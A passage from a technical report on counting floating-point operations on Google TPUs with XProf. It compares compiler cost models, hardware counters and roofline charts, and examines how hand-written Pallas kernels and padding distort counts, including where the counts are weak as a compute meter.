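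XProf again calculates the rates by dividing compiler data by measured durations. To get a utilization percentage, it divides the rate by the chip's peak, which comes from a third source, the hardware specification. That peak is based on a certain clock speed. If the chip lowers its frequency, for example because of heat, a fully occupied matrix unit will have a utilization below 100%. The continuous mode records voltage and frequency alongside the trace, which helps identify such cases.

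An older definition of the table's data format, preserved in Rust Digger's *op profile.proto*, expresses an operation's time as a share of the time for all operations. It expresses the operation's FLOPs as a share of the number the chip could have performed at its peak during the whole program. Utilization is the second share divided by the first. If an operation takes 50% of the time and performs 20% of the possible FLOPs, its utilization is 40%, and the difference between the shares, 30% of the chip's potential, is wasted. A side benefit of this format, according to a comment in the file, is that it "does not reveal the peak core FLOPS of the hardware".

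The file also has a field for the raw number of FLOPs, with the comment "Total floating-point operations performed". Someone reading only the data format could easily take the number for a measurement.

Sorting operations by wasted time can change which one an engineer optimizes first. An operation that takes 100 milliseconds at 90% utilization wastes 10 milliseconds, while one that takes 30 milliseconds at 20% utilization wastes 24. The second is the better target, although it would rank lower in a list sorted by time taken.

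The table shows that time was lost but often not why. *Fake Runs, Real Fixes* (2025), a paper on analysing performance through simulation, gives a simplified example with two consecutive fused operations. The second has a lower average rate than expected because it is waiting for a data transfer that should have started during or before the first. An average for each HLO operation does not show this, because the fix involves a different row of the table. Averages are less of a problem for someone who only wants the total number of operations, since the total does not depend on when the chip was idle within an operation.

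### The roofline chart

Low utilization doesn't always mean that a program is inefficient. Some operations do so little arithmetic for each byte that the memory can't deliver data fast enough to keep the chip busy. XProf's roofline chart shows the highest rate that an operation could reach, using a formula from OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*:

highest rate = min(operational intensity × peak memory bandwidth, peak FLOP/s).

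On a chart of FLOP/s against operational intensity, this limit rises and then becomes flat at the ridge point. The operational intensity there is the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. A TPU v5e has a peak of 197 TFLOP/s in bfloat16 and a memory bandwidth of 819 GB/s, so it needs about 240 FLOPs per byte to reach its peak.

Adding two matrices in bfloat16 takes one FLOP per element and moves six bytes, since the chip reads two numbers and writes one, so the intensity is one sixth of a FLOP per byte. If all the data are in HBM, the highest possible rate is about 137 GFLOP/s, or 0.07% of the chip's peak. An addition that reached this rate could hardly be any faster, despite its very low utilization.

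A point's horizontal position comes entirely from the compiler, and its vertical position combines the compiler's FLOPs with measured time. If the FLOP count for an operation is half the correct value, the point is too far left and too low. An operation limited by arithmetic could then appear to be limited by memory.

XProf has two roofline charts. The first covers the whole program, with points for the full capture, each complete training step and the average of those steps, plus a point whose FLOP rate comes from hardware counters. The second shows only the 1,000 individual operations that took the most time. It helps find bottlenecks, but a complete inventory of the work would have to come from the tables.

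### A multiplication of 17.59 trillion operations

For a single large multiplication, it is possible to check by hand how well the count, the time and the chip's peak agree. Austin and colleagues use a layer of a mock language model that multiplies an input of shape (32, 1024, 8192) by a matrix of shape (8192, 32768). The first two dimensions of the input together make 32,768 rows. By the rule for matrix multiplication, the operation requires

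2 × 32 × 1,024 × 8,192 × 32,768 = 17.59 trillion FLOPs.

They ran it on eight cores of TPU v2, an early generation, each with a peak of 23 TFLOP/s. The program divides the input into four parts and the matrix into two, so each core performs one eighth of the work, or 2.2 trillion FLOPs. At the combined peak of 184 TFLOP/s, the multiplication should take 95.6 milliseconds. The trace showed 96, which gives a rate of 183 TFLOP/s and a utilization of 99.6%. (With the time rounded to a whole millisecond, the exact figure could be half a percentage point higher or lower.)

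A personal blog post, *TPU Profiling*, reports the same multiplication on a single TPU v5e. At the peak rate it would take 89.3 milliseconds. In the trace it took 94.1 milliseconds, which corresponds to 187 TFLOP/s, or 95% of the peak. The post is weaker evidence than the textbook, but the result is plausible and comes from a different chip.

Communication between chips takes time but adds hardly any arithmetic. In the textbook's example, the cores also exchange and combine partial results, 134 MB for each part. Austin and colleagues predicted that this would take about 1.1 milliseconds, and the profile showed 1.13. Steps like this are one reason a complete program has lower utilization than its best multiplication.

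These examples are good evidence that the method works for large, regular operations. They also show how to check the compiler's count against the measured time. A v5e can perform at most 18.5 trillion bfloat16 FLOPs in 94.1 milliseconds, so a compiler count of 25 trillion would have given a utilization of 135%, which is obviously wrong.

This check can catch a count that is too high, but not one that is too low. If the count had been 8.8 trillion, half the correct number, XProf would have reported a utilization of 47%. That would look plausible, because a chip that spends half its time waiting for data has about the same utilization. This is a serious weakness in a meter, since a developer who wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have a reason to understate the count.

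## What the chip's own counters record

The compiler's count can be too low without looking wrong, so an independent check is useful. Hardware counters, which are registers on the chip that record events as they happen, can provide one, but converting their readings into FLOPs requires further information.

### Where XProf shows counters

XProf's overview page has an MXU utilization figure that comes from hardware counters. According to OpenXLA's *Overview Page*, the figure appears only for training runs. XProf identifies these runs by looking for backward-pass operations.

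OpenXLA's roofline chart for the whole program shows two points for the same period, one based on the chip's counters and the other on XLA's cost model. Suppose the compiler's point is at 60 TFLOP/s and the counters' point is at 90. The program may contain a custom call whose operations XLA could not count, or a third of the matrix unit's work may have been padding. The chart alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the gap shows that the compiler's number needs checking.

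OpenXLA's *Perf Counters* describes a table of the raw values. Each row shows a counter's name and its value in decimal and hexadecimal. Users can filter the table by host, chip or group of counters, and it hides zero-valued counters by default. Google says there are more than 16,000 counters in total. It calls those in its example "unprivileged", which suggests that there are others ordinary users can't read.

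XProf usually clears the counters at the start of a profile and reads them once at the end. The table therefore gives totals for the whole profile and does not show which operation caused the events.

Reading the counters once at the end avoids a problem with traces, which can lose entries when their buffers overflow. Each counter keeps its total on the chip, and at eight bytes per value, 16,000 counters would take up 128 kB whether the profile lasted three seconds or an hour. The counters also run throughout the profile, whereas the TensorCore utilization metric in Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* samples only 10 microseconds of every second.

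XProf's fourth tool, the Utilization Viewer, turns some of the thousands of raw counter values into percentages. In an example from Google, it shows an average utilization of 7.3% for the MXU's bus, which carries its data. The release notes on OpenXLA's *XProf v2.22.2* list the Utilization Viewer and the Perf Counters table among the additions in version 2.21.6, from March 12, 2026. According to their documentation, both tools are available only in nightly builds, which are automatic versions that developers use for testing.

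### The Utilization Viewer's formulas

The viewer divides the number of instructions a unit received by the number it could have handled in the same number of cycles. OpenXLA's *Utilization Viewer* gives these formulas, where C is the number of cycles in the profile:

| Unit | Highest rate | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar unit | 2 instructions per cycle | (count_s0_instruction + count_s1_instruction) / 2C |
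| Vector arithmetic units | 2 per cycle | (count_v0_instruction + count_v1_instruction) / 2C |
| Vector stores | 1 per cycle | count_vector_store / C |
| Vector loads | 1 per cycle | count_vector_load / C |
| Matrix unit (MXU) | 1 per 8 cycles | count_matmul / (C/8) |
| Transpose unit | 1 per 8 cycles | count_transpose / (C/8) |
| Reduction and permutation unit | 1 per 8 cycles | count_rpu_instruction / (C/8) |

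If a profile lasts 8 million cycles, the MXU can handle at most 1 million matrix instructions. If count_matmul is 250,000, MXU utilization is 25%. Hovering over the bar shows "achieved" as 250,000 and "peak" as 1 million. Chip makers usually use these words for FLOP/s, but here they refer to numbers of instructions.

Because the formula uses cycles, the result doesn't fall when the chip lowers its clock speed. An MXU that is busy in every cycle is 100% utilized even if the chip runs at 80% of its normal frequency. In that case, XProf's utilization figure based on the compiler's FLOPs would be 80%.

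Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, correct for this on Nvidia's chips by multiplying the share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active by the ratio of the current clock speed to the maximum. This adds some noise, because each reading of the clock speed covers only a single moment, and the speed can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second. A total count of operations doesn't need this correction, because an instruction performs the same work at any clock speed.

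The Utilization Viewer also shows memory traffic, measured by counters of the bytes transferred. It has bars for 14 paths between the chip's memories, the host and the links to other chips. An engineer can check the compiler's estimate in HLO Op Stats against these measurements for the whole program, but not for individual operations.

OpenXLA doesn't specify which TPU generation these formulas apply to. Its page describes a chip with two "Tensor Nodes" and has no bars for SparseCores, which Google's version from March includes. The release notes mention separate Utilization Viewer logic for TPU v7 (Ironwood). The published formulas may therefore describe an older chip, and the limit of one matrix instruction per eight cycles may not apply to Ironwood.

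### Sampling counters during a run

A total for the whole profile can't show when the MXU was idle, but XProf can also read selected counters at regular intervals and plot them on the same timeline as the trace. OpenXLA's *XProf Kernel User Guide* gives a minimum interval of 1 and a default of 10,000 microseconds. A simpler setting for people who write their own TPU routines reads some standard TensorCore counters every microsecond. On a 2 GHz core, a microsecond is 2,000 cycles, enough for 250 matrix instructions at one per eight cycles.

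XProf scales each line on the timeline to the highest value in view, so the line's height isn't a percentage. In Google's example, a counter rises by 100 cycles in 500 nanoseconds. At 2 GHz, 500 nanoseconds is 1,000 cycles, so the unit was busy for 10% of the time, even if the line reaches the top of its row.

Developers select counters by number. To find a counter's number, they display the full Perf Counters table, including counters with a value of zero, and subtract one from the counter's row number. XProf also has ready-made sets of counters for common purposes, such as measuring computation on the TensorCore or traffic to HBM.

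Frequent sampling produces a lot of data. Google gives a limit of 28 counters per core. Reading all 28 every microsecond, at 64 bits per counter, would produce 224 MB per second for each core, excluding timestamps. The default interval would produce about 22 kB per second, or 58 GB in 30 days.

Developers can store each value in 8, 16 or 32 bits instead of 64, or drop its lowest bits. A 16-bit field holds values up to 65,535, and a fully busy MXU on a 2 GHz core would exceed that in about 262 microseconds. If XProf keeps only the lower bits, the stored value would restart from zero about 38 times between two readings at the default interval, and the increase between them would be far too small. The default of 64 bits avoids this problem.

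XProf can also read the counters at events in the program, such as entering or leaving a custom call, and these readings can be less than a microsecond apart. Subtracting the reading at the start of a routine from the one at the end gives the number of matrix instructions issued in between. This is probably the most useful of the counter tools for counting the work in a particular routine.

The limit of 28 also applies to event-triggered sampling. Google describes a grid of 4 × 28 counters for up to four active SparseCores. Although 28 is less than 0.2% of the counters in the full table, it is enough for counting arithmetic, which needs only the matrix and vector instructions and perhaps the cycles. The limit is a greater problem for an engineer who doesn't yet know what is slowing a program down.

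### Which TPUs have these functions

According to OpenXLA's hardware table, periodic sampling requires TPU7x (Ironwood) or a later chip and isn't available on the v4, v5e or v6e. Event-triggered sampling uses the same main setting, so it presumably has the same requirement.

According to a note in that table, hardware performance counters in general require TPU v7x or later. This conflicts with OpenXLA's own statement that all TPUs and GPUs provide them. Older chips most likely have counters but can't sample them in this way. If so, a v6e user could get a total for the profile but not a series of readings. The release notes mention counter definitions specifically for TPU v7, so the table of raw values may also be less complete on older chips.

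OpenXLA's wording, "TPU7x+", suggests that the eighth generation will have these functions. Customers can't yet confirm this because Google Cloud has not released those chips to them.

Users can also turn the counters off, which matters to anyone hoping to use them as a meter. OpenXLA's *Advanced Profiler Options* lists the setting `tpu_perf_counters`, which enables or disables them for a profile. Other settings record power levels and throttling, when the chip slows down to stay within its limits, and could help explain a low instruction rate.

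### Google's ranking of metrics

In June 2026, Google published a "Hierarchy of Trust" for XProf's metrics. Readings that come directly from hardware registers are at the top, labeled "100% Trustworthy". Figures that depend on XLA's cost models rank lower. Google advises caution with these and warns that for custom kernels they can be badly skewed or not work at all.

The same post shows how counters can help with a matrix multiplication that a developer has divided into tiles. The MXU may spend much of its time waiting for data from HBM even when the compiler's analysis shows no problem with the sequence of instructions. The developer can detect these waits with a counter called sync_wait, which rises sharply while they last. Google's example reduces them with triple buffering, which reserves space for three blocks of data so that the chip can load some while it works on another. This cut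 the running time by about 30%, from 125.5 to 88 microseconds, and the number of synchronization events fell sharply.

The change raises the rate by 43%, but the multiplication still requires the same number of FLOPs. The number of matrix instructions should also be the same if the tiles did not change. The example is good evidence that counters can locate delays that a cost model misses, but it doesn't test whether the counters count operations correctly.

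I would change the ranking for that purpose, because a register can count instructions with complete reliability while the FLOP figure derived from that count is wrong by a factor of four.

### From instructions to FLOPs

The size of the MXU's grid is the first thing needed for the conversion. According to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, a fully loaded 128 by 128 grid can multiply an 8 by 128 matrix by a 128 by 128 matrix every eight cycles. This matches the Utilization Viewer's limit of one instruction per eight cycles. By the rule for matrix multiplication, each instruction then performs

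2 × 8 × 128 × 128 = 262,144 FLOPs.

If an instruction for a 256 by 256 grid also takes eight rows of data, it performs 2 × 8 × 256 × 256 = 1,048,576 FLOPs. A count_matmul of 1 million could therefore mean 262 billion FLOPs on a chip with a 128 by 128 grid, or 1.05 trillion on a chip with a 256 by 256 grid.

The v5e has four MXUs in its single TensorCore, and the v6e has two, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v6e*. The Utilization Viewer's formula allows one instruction per eight cycles for the matrix unit as a whole. OpenXLA doesn't explain whether count_matmul covers one MXU or all the MXUs in a core. On a v5e, the wrong assumption could change the result by a factor of four.

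Published peak rates provide a check on the conversion. The v5e has four MXUs, each a grid of 128 by 128, which together perform 131,072 FLOPs per cycle, so it needs a clock speed of 1.5 GHz to reach its peak of 197 TFLOP/s. The v5p has two TensorCores with four such MXUs each, and needs 1.75 GHz to reach its peak of 459 TFLOP/s. Both speeds are plausible. The v6e has two MXUs of 256 by 256 and would need 3.5 GHz, twice the speed of the v5p, to reach its peak of 918 TFLOP/s. It seems more likely that each MXU does more work per cycle than its dimensions suggest, or that the published MXU count is incomplete. Until Google explains this, an outsider's conversion for the v6e could be wrong by a factor of two.

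The number format causes a further difficulty. XProf estimates the timing of individual instructions from a table of the cycles each type should take. According to OpenXLA, a matrix instruction takes eight cycles for 32-bit numbers, two for packed bfloat16 and one for small integers. Only the first fits the Utilization Viewer's limit. If the MXU could accept a bfloat16 instruction every two cycles, the viewer's formula would give a utilization of 400%. The two pages may describe different TPU generations, or count_matmul may not count the same instructions as the table. Either way, the published information isn't enough for a reliable conversion.

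A user can look up the number formats in the HLO graph, but the conversion then depends partly on the compiler again. An engineer who trusts the graph can accept this, but it is a weakness for an auditor who wanted the counters because they were independent of the graph.

Nvidia's chips have a similar limitation. Pedersen and colleagues' measure shows how busy the Tensor Cores are but not which number format they are processing. This helps when measuring efficiency, because the same formula works for every format, but to count FLOPs someone has to supply the peak rate for the format in use. Nvidia's profiler also has separate operation counters for different formats, which Pedersen and colleagues used in their controlled tests. OpenXLA's TPU documentation describes no equivalent.

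The TPU counters that OpenXLA explains record instructions, cycles, waits and bytes, but none counts FLOPs directly. The roofline chart includes a counter-based point in FLOP/s, but OpenXLA describes that rate as "derived from" counters and doesn't publish the conversion. Most of the 16,000 raw values have no public explanation, so there could be a FLOP counter among them. Until Google identifies one, the FLOP figure is best treated as calculated from counter readings.

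A count of matrix instructions leaves out the vector unit's arithmetic, which is a small share of the total for most large models. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025), a paper on selecting the largest values in a list, estimates that MXUs provide more than 95% of a TPU's arithmetic capacity. The hardware description in *How To Scale Your Model* suggests an even higher share. A v4 core has 2,048 vector arithmetic units, while its four MXUs can perform 131,072 FLOPs per cycle. If each vector unit performs one operation per cycle, the vector units add about 1.5% to the MXUs' capacity.

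These are shares of capacity, so a program with few matrix multiplications could still do most of its arithmetic on the vector unit. The counters for vector instructions would show that this unit was busy, but not how much of its work was floating-point arithmetic, because the unit also processes integers.

### How padding inflates the count

In the earlier example of a 100 by 100 multiplication on a 128 by 128 grid, padding raises the arithmetic to 1.64 times the static count. Calculating the total from instructions raises the ratio to 1.70 if each instruction takes eight rows of input, because 100 rows then need 13 instructions and the last one is half empty.

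The ratio depends on how closely the block's dimensions fit the grid. Ignoring the rows of input, simple geometry gives the following:

| Weight block | Ratio on a 128 × 128 grid | Ratio on a 256 × 256 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 1.64 | 6.55 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 128 × 4,096 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4,100 × 4,100 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The true ratio may be lower if the chip can put two small blocks on the grid at once. *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, in the documentation for the language model library MaxText, says that two 128 by 128 operations on a v6e or Ironwood have half the efficiency of one that fills the grid. Each small operation covers a quarter of the grid, so the efficiency would be a quarter if each had the grid to itself. The hardware or compiler may therefore be able to combine them.

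Attention layers are probably the most important case. They compare tokens using vectors whose length, the head dimension, is often 64 or 128. Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues report in *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* that comparing tokens at these lengths leaves half or more of the MXU's capacity unused. With 8,192 tokens and a head dimension of 128, the comparison requires 17.2 billion FLOPs per head. If half the grid contains only padding, a total calculated from matrix instructions would be 34.4 billion.

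For large matrices, the effect is much smaller. Pedersen and colleagues measured it on Nvidia's H100 and GB200 by running matrix multiplications of many sizes and comparing the hardware's operation count with 2mkn. For square matrices with sides of at least 4,096 that were multiples of 128, the hardware performed 2–3% more operations on average and about 9% more at most. With random dimensions of at least 4,096, the average was around 5% and the maximum about 12%. For matrices smaller than 512, the excess could be more than 50%. These percentages don't apply directly to TPUs, since Nvidia's software divides matrices into different tiles, but they suggest that padding alone rarely explains a large discrepancy in a program that consists mainly of large multiplications.

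A total calculated from the model's design also leaves out recomputation, which adds about 25–30% to the arithmetic, according to Jajoo and colleagues. XLA's count for the compiled program is therefore a better comparison for the counters.

Even an imperfect hardware count can expose a serious error in a formula. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs with a reported utilization of 54.27% of the chips' peak rate, apparently one of the best results in Nvidia's fleet. The hardware counters showed 25.58%. The framework's formula had greatly overstated the number of FLOPs because it did not account for part of the model's design. On a TPU, the two points on XProf's roofline chart allow a similar comparison if one can estimate how much of the difference comes from padding.

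## Hand-written kernels, where the two kinds of count part

The compiler's count and the chip's counters are likely to differ most in programs with hand-written kernels. A kernel is a routine that runs on the chip as one unit. XLA normally generates all the kernels a program needs, but programmers can write their own in Pallas, an extension to JAX. JAX's *Pallas* recommends this where XLA's automatic optimizations fall short, such as when a programmer wants direct control over how data move through the chip's memories. Pallas kernels appear in the HLO graph as custom calls, and XLA has no operation count for them.

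### Why large models use them

Pallas kernels are a standard part of large language models on TPUs. According to MaxText's *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, the library uses one by default for attention when training models such as DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama. It uses others for attention when serving models, and for the expert layers of DeepSeek, Llama 4, Mixtral and Qwen-MoE.

Attention kernels are written by hand to reduce memory traffic. With eight attention heads, a text of 4,096 tokens and a head dimension of 128, comparing every token with every other gives 134 million scores, which fill 268 MB in bfloat16. Writing them to HBM and reading them back once would take a v6e about 0.33 milliseconds, while all the matrix arithmetic would take 0.075 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. A FlashAttention kernel splits the calculation into tiles that fit in on-chip memory and keeps running totals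 for the softmax, so it never stores the full table of scores.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many small networks, called experts, and some experts receive more tokens than others. Suppose 1,024 tokens go to eight experts, one expert per token, and the busiest expert receives 300. An ordinary batched multiplication would pad every expert's share to 300 rows, so 57% of the 2,400 rows would be padding. Megablox, the Pallas kernel that MaxText uses for these layers, uses a table of which tokens go to which expert and skips the padded regions.

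*JAXBench* compared eight hand-tuned Pallas kernels with XLA's code on a v6e. The kernel for ragged paged attention, which handles texts of different lengths and reads from scattered blocks of memory, was up to 16.3 times faster, and FlashAttention was up to 3.5 times faster. Large ordinary matrix multiplications showed no improvement, because XLA already ran them close to the limit of the matrix unit. MaxText likewise advises programmers to leave such multiplications to XLA.

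XLA can therefore still count most of the arithmetic in many models, but it omits a larger share when the texts are longer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the ordinary matrix multiplications take about 140 billion FLOPs per token in the forward pass, two for each parameter. If the model has 80 layers, each with attention heads totaling 8,192 dimensions, and each token attends only to those before it, the attention kernels add an average of 11 billion FLOPs per token for texts of 8,192 tokens, or 7% of the total. For texts of 131,072 tokens, they add 172 billion, or 55%. In a mixture-of-experts model that uses Megablox, the count could also omit the expert layers, which may account for most of the remaining arithmetic.

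### Why XLA has no count for them

On TPUs, a separate compiler backend called Mosaic generates the code for a Pallas custom call. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026), a paper on a kernel for serving language models, calls Mosaic an "escape hatch" from the standard XLA pipeline. The kernel enters the HLO graph as a single custom operation with encoded metadata. Mosaic extracts the metadata, then translates and optimizes the kernel. The kernel rejoins the standard pipeline at the level of LLO, close to machine code, where the compiler applies its final optimizations.

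XLA computes its static count from the HLO graph, which contains the shapes of a hand-written kernel's inputs and outputs but not the operations inside it. The shapes alone don't determine the count. A kernel that takes three arrays of 8 × 4,096 × 128 and returns a fourth could multiply the first two element by element and add the third, which takes 8.4 million FLOPs, or it could compute attention, which takes 69 billion.

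Even a counting rule for each well-known kernel would fail for ragged attention, because the amount of work depends on the lengths of the texts in each batch.

### Zero GFLOP/s on a busy chip

When a chip is busy running a Pallas kernel, two XProf commands, `get_roofline_model` and `get_overview`, can report 0.0 GFLOP/s and 0.0% MXU utilization, with the kernel's bottleneck listed as "Unknown". OpenXLA attributes the zeros to a missing cost model for `tpu_custom_call`, the operation that contains the kernel.

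An engineer can often work out the missing limit by hand. *JAXBench* does this for ragged paged attention with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-405B, in which 16 query heads share each set of stored keys and values. The chip can use each stored value for at most 16 queries, which caps the operational intensity at 16 FLOPs per byte, however long the texts are. A v6e needs about 560 FLOPs per byte to reach its peak, so memory limits the kernel to at most 26 TFLOP/s, or 2.9% of the peak. XProf's count of zero would therefore omit relatively few operations for a kernel that takes a lot of chip time.

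OpenXLA's warning conflicts with its description of the overview page, where it says the MXU figure for training runs comes from hardware counters. A counter of matrix instructions should go up no matter which compiler produced them. If the figure came from such a counter, it could not be zero when a Pallas kernel kept the MXU busy.

The restriction to training runs may explain part of this. A test that only calls an attention kernel has no backward pass, so XProf would not treat it as training, and the command might print 0.0 for a missing figure. The command and the web page may also take their numbers from different sources. But OpenXLA does not limit the warning to inference, and neither page mentions the other's account. The same question applies to the roofline tool, because OpenXLA lists a counter-based point on its chart and the warning makes no exception for it. Resolving the conflict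 would require the code that fills in these fields. Users can test their own version by running a large Pallas multiplication in a short training loop and checking whether the MXU figure stays at zero.

A zero for a whole program is easy to notice. The error is harder to detect when a program mixes Pallas kernels with ordinary operations, as most do. Suppose a program runs at 50% of the chip's peak, and its Pallas kernels do 40% of the arithmetic. If XProf counts the kernels' time but none of their operations, it will report 30%, a common value for a program that needs some tuning.

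The omission can also carry over into other tools. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of traces from language-model runs, with software that calculates metrics from them. For TPUs, the software calculates utilization by adding up only the positive values in the trace's `model_flops` field. This keeps XLA's −1 for "unknown" from reducing the total, but a kernel without a count still adds nothing. If two programs do the same arithmetic and only one uses Pallas for attention, that program could have the lower utilization even if it is faster.

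### The FlashAttention test

OpenXLA tested its tracing options by running a Pallas FlashAttention kernel for ten iterations on bfloat16 arrays of 8 × 4,096 × 128. The tests used a single v6e chip and a group of four v7x (Ironwood) chips. In one run, the compiler only registered debug information about the kernel's low-level instructions. In the other, it also inserted markers into the kernel to record its progress in detail.

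| | Debug information only | With fine tracing |
|---|---|---|
| v6e: trace size | 19.8 MB | 127 MB |
| v6e: operation statistics | 10×, 28.4 ms | No data, or only idle time |
| v6e: time in kernel statistics | 28,363 µs | Kernel missing |
| v7x: trace size | 115 MB | 1.42 GB |
| v7x: time in kernel statistics | 29,725 µs | 27,098 µs |

With fine tracing on the v6e, the FlashAttention kernel disappeared from the statistics, although the chip had still run it. The only entry left in the kernel table was "barrier-cores", at 25,672 microseconds. The kernel most likely went missing because the markers produced more data than the hardware's trace buffer could hold. OpenXLA warns of such overflows and advises users to record fewer markers when they occur.

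On the v7x the kernel stayed in the table, but its listed time fell by 8.8%. OpenXLA doesn't explain the drop. Adding markers should not make a kernel faster, so lost trace events are a more plausible explanation. An error of this size would raise a calculated rate by almost 10% and is harder to notice than a missing row.

In June, Google told developers to turn on both debug information and fine tracing to see inside custom calls. By default, OpenXLA now recommends only the debug information, which leaves the ordinary statistics intact, and treats fine tracing as optional.

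Neither run produced an operation count, but the shapes allow one. If the array's dimensions are heads, tokens and head dimension, and every token attends to every other, calculating the scores takes

8 × 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 128 = 34.4 billion FLOPs.

Using the scores to weight the values takes the same number of FLOPs, for a total of 68.7 billion per call. Softmax would add less than 1%. Ten calls take 687 billion FLOPs, and XLA's cost model counts none of them. If the kernel skips the later tokens, as it would in most language models, the total is about half as large.

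The kernel's rate depends on whether the 28.4 milliseconds is the time for all ten calls or for one, which OpenXLA doesn't specify. The total is more likely, because XProf's operation table sorts by total time and the entry gives the number of executions just before the time. In that case, each call took 2.84 milliseconds and the kernel ran at 24 TFLOP/s, or 2.6% of the v6e's peak. If the time is for a single call, the rate is 2.4 TFLOP/s, or 0.26% of peak.

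Both rates are low for a kernel whose arithmetic would take 0.075 milliseconds at the peak rate. The times on the two chips differ by only 5%, with the newer v7x slower, which suggests that something other than matrix arithmetic limited the speed. OpenXLA was testing traces rather than speed and may not have tuned the kernel. *JAXBench* tried 203 configurations for its eight kernels, and this tuning made one of them, Megablox, 2.79 times faster than with the default block sizes.

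In the same test, fine tracing on the v6e added 107 MB of data for what was probably 28 milliseconds of kernel time. At that rate, tracing one busy chip for 30 days would produce about 10 petabytes, and the trace would still have gaps.

### Estimates declared by the kernel's author

Programmers can supply their own estimate through `cost_estimate`, an optional argument of the function that runs a Pallas kernel. JAX lists the argument without explaining it. The estimate gives the number of FLOPs, transcendental functions and bytes of memory traffic. Since October 2024, according to JAX's *Pallas Changelog*, programmers have also been able to generate it automatically with `pl.estimate_cost`, which uses a reference function, an ordinary JAX version of the same calculation.

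A reference function is a sensible starting point for an estimate, because JAX can analyse its operations. But programmers often write kernels to avoid some of the work the reference does. If the reference calculates all the scores and then masks half of them, the estimate would be about twice the work of a kernel that skips the masked half.

MaxText publishes the source code of a kernel with a declared estimate. The kernel handles ragged attention during text generation, when each new token attends to the stored keys and values of the text so far. A comment describes the calculation as approximate:

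FLOPs = batch size × heads × n × (2d + n + 2d),

where n is the number of positions in the store and d is the head dimension. The two terms of 2d are the matrix arithmetic for one new token, once for the keys and once for the values. The n in the middle is for softmax, and it is far too large. One new token has only n scores per head, so softmax should take four or five operations per position rather than n. With 4,096 positions and a head dimension of 128, the formula gives 4,608 FLOPs per position, about nine times what the calculation requires.

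The formula also assumes that every text fills the whole store. The kernel processes the store in blocks of 256 positions and skips the blocks beyond the end of the text. A text of 700 tokens needs three of the 16 blocks. For that text, the declared count is almost 50 times the number of operations the kernel performs.

Such an error may do little harm during compilation. A third-party library called EasyDeL has a function of the same name and describes its estimate as "used to inform the Pallas compiler". The compiler probably uses the estimate for scheduling. If a kernel is estimated to run for a long time, XLA can schedule a data transfer to run at the same time, and a rough estimate is enough for that. Memory traffic probably determines this kernel's running time anyway, so the byte count may matter more than the FLOP count.

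The public documentation doesn't show that the declared FLOPs reach XProf. OpenXLA says that XLA has no cost model for these calls, and it makes no exception for kernels with a declared estimate. A user could check by running the same kernel twice, once with a far too high estimate, and comparing the rates in HLO Op Stats.

If the estimates did reach XProf, it would show plausible rates instead of zeros. That would be convenient for engineers but worse for metering, because the operation count would be whatever the kernel's developer had declared. The developer could declare half the true number without changing the kernel's results.

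### Measured boundaries and modelled cycles

Fine tracing can also show what happens inside a kernel. XProf's Trace Viewer displays the kernel's LLO instructions on the same timeline as the rest of the program, with separate tracks for units such as the MXU. These tracks combine measurements with estimates.

The compiler inserts trace points into the stream of LLO bundles, and two settings control how many. With the first, the compiler tries to add a trace point every ten bundles if an existing bundle has room. The second guarantees that no more than ten bundles pass without one, if necessary by creating an extra bundle that contains only the trace point. These extra bundles slightly change the program being measured. Both settings have "frequency" in their names but specify an interval, so a developer who is losing events has to raise them, for instance to 50 or 100.

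The chip records times only at the trace points. XProf estimates the times of the instructions between them from a table of expected cycle counts, which differ between chip generations. For example, an exponential takes two cycles on a v5e and one on a v6e, while a packed transpose takes 17 on a v5e and four on a v6e. XProf converts these cycles into ticks of the chip's global clock and spaces the instructions between the two measured times.

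Suppose two trace points are 100 cycles apart, and the instructions between them should take 40 cycles according to the table. The chip evidently spent the other 60 cycles waiting, but the trace doesn't record which instruction was delayed. With the default settings, the developer can place the delay within about ten bundles. Raising the interval to 100 to stop the trace from losing events widens that range to about 100 bundles.

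Google's two posts from 2026 describe the tracks differently. The March post promised exact execution times and block utilization "rather than relying on static compiler estimates". The June post attributes the utilization in the same tracks to static analysis. At least for utilization, the June post fits better with OpenXLA's documentation, which describes custom call profiling as tracing static bundles without visibility into how the chip's components behave at run time. The execution times in the March post are exact only at the trace points.

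The difference matters when a unit has to wait. Static analysis shows the MXU as fully used if every available slot has an instruction for it, even if the chip then stalls half the time waiting for data.

Every kernel becomes LLO instructions, whether it came through XLA or Mosaic, so LLO analysis might seem a good replacement for the missing FLOP count. Its static part also works on chips older than Ironwood, including the v5e and v6e. The lost events in the FlashAttention test did not affect the static part, which found 103,224 instructions in ten modules on the v6e both with and without fine tracing.

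But the analysis counted instructions in the program, and a loop can run the same instruction many times. If a matrix instruction on the v6e multiplies eight rows by a full 256 by 256 grid, the ten calls need at least 655,360 matrix instructions, over six times the total number of instructions the analysis found. Even if each did twice as much work, the calls would need over three times that total. Most of the arithmetic must therefore happen in loops, and a total would again depend on how often they ran. XProf's text listing of the LLO program doesn't help, because it replaces the bodies of inner loops with a note that they are not available.

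Fine tracing also requires JAX 0.11.0, from July 2026, or later. Google's default TPU machines come with Python 3.10, which limits JAX to a much older version and can leave the LLO profile empty. Developers must also apply the settings before the program loads JAX. Settings applied later have no effect and raise no error, so the first sign of the mistake is missing data in the profile.

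## What Google Cloud's continuous telemetry measures

A training run can last for months, but a profile usually covers only a few seconds of it. For the rest of the run, the main source of information is telemetry, a stream of readings that Google Cloud collects whether or not anyone is profiling. These readings are much coarser than a profile. They give how busy a chip is as a percentage, and none is a count of operations.

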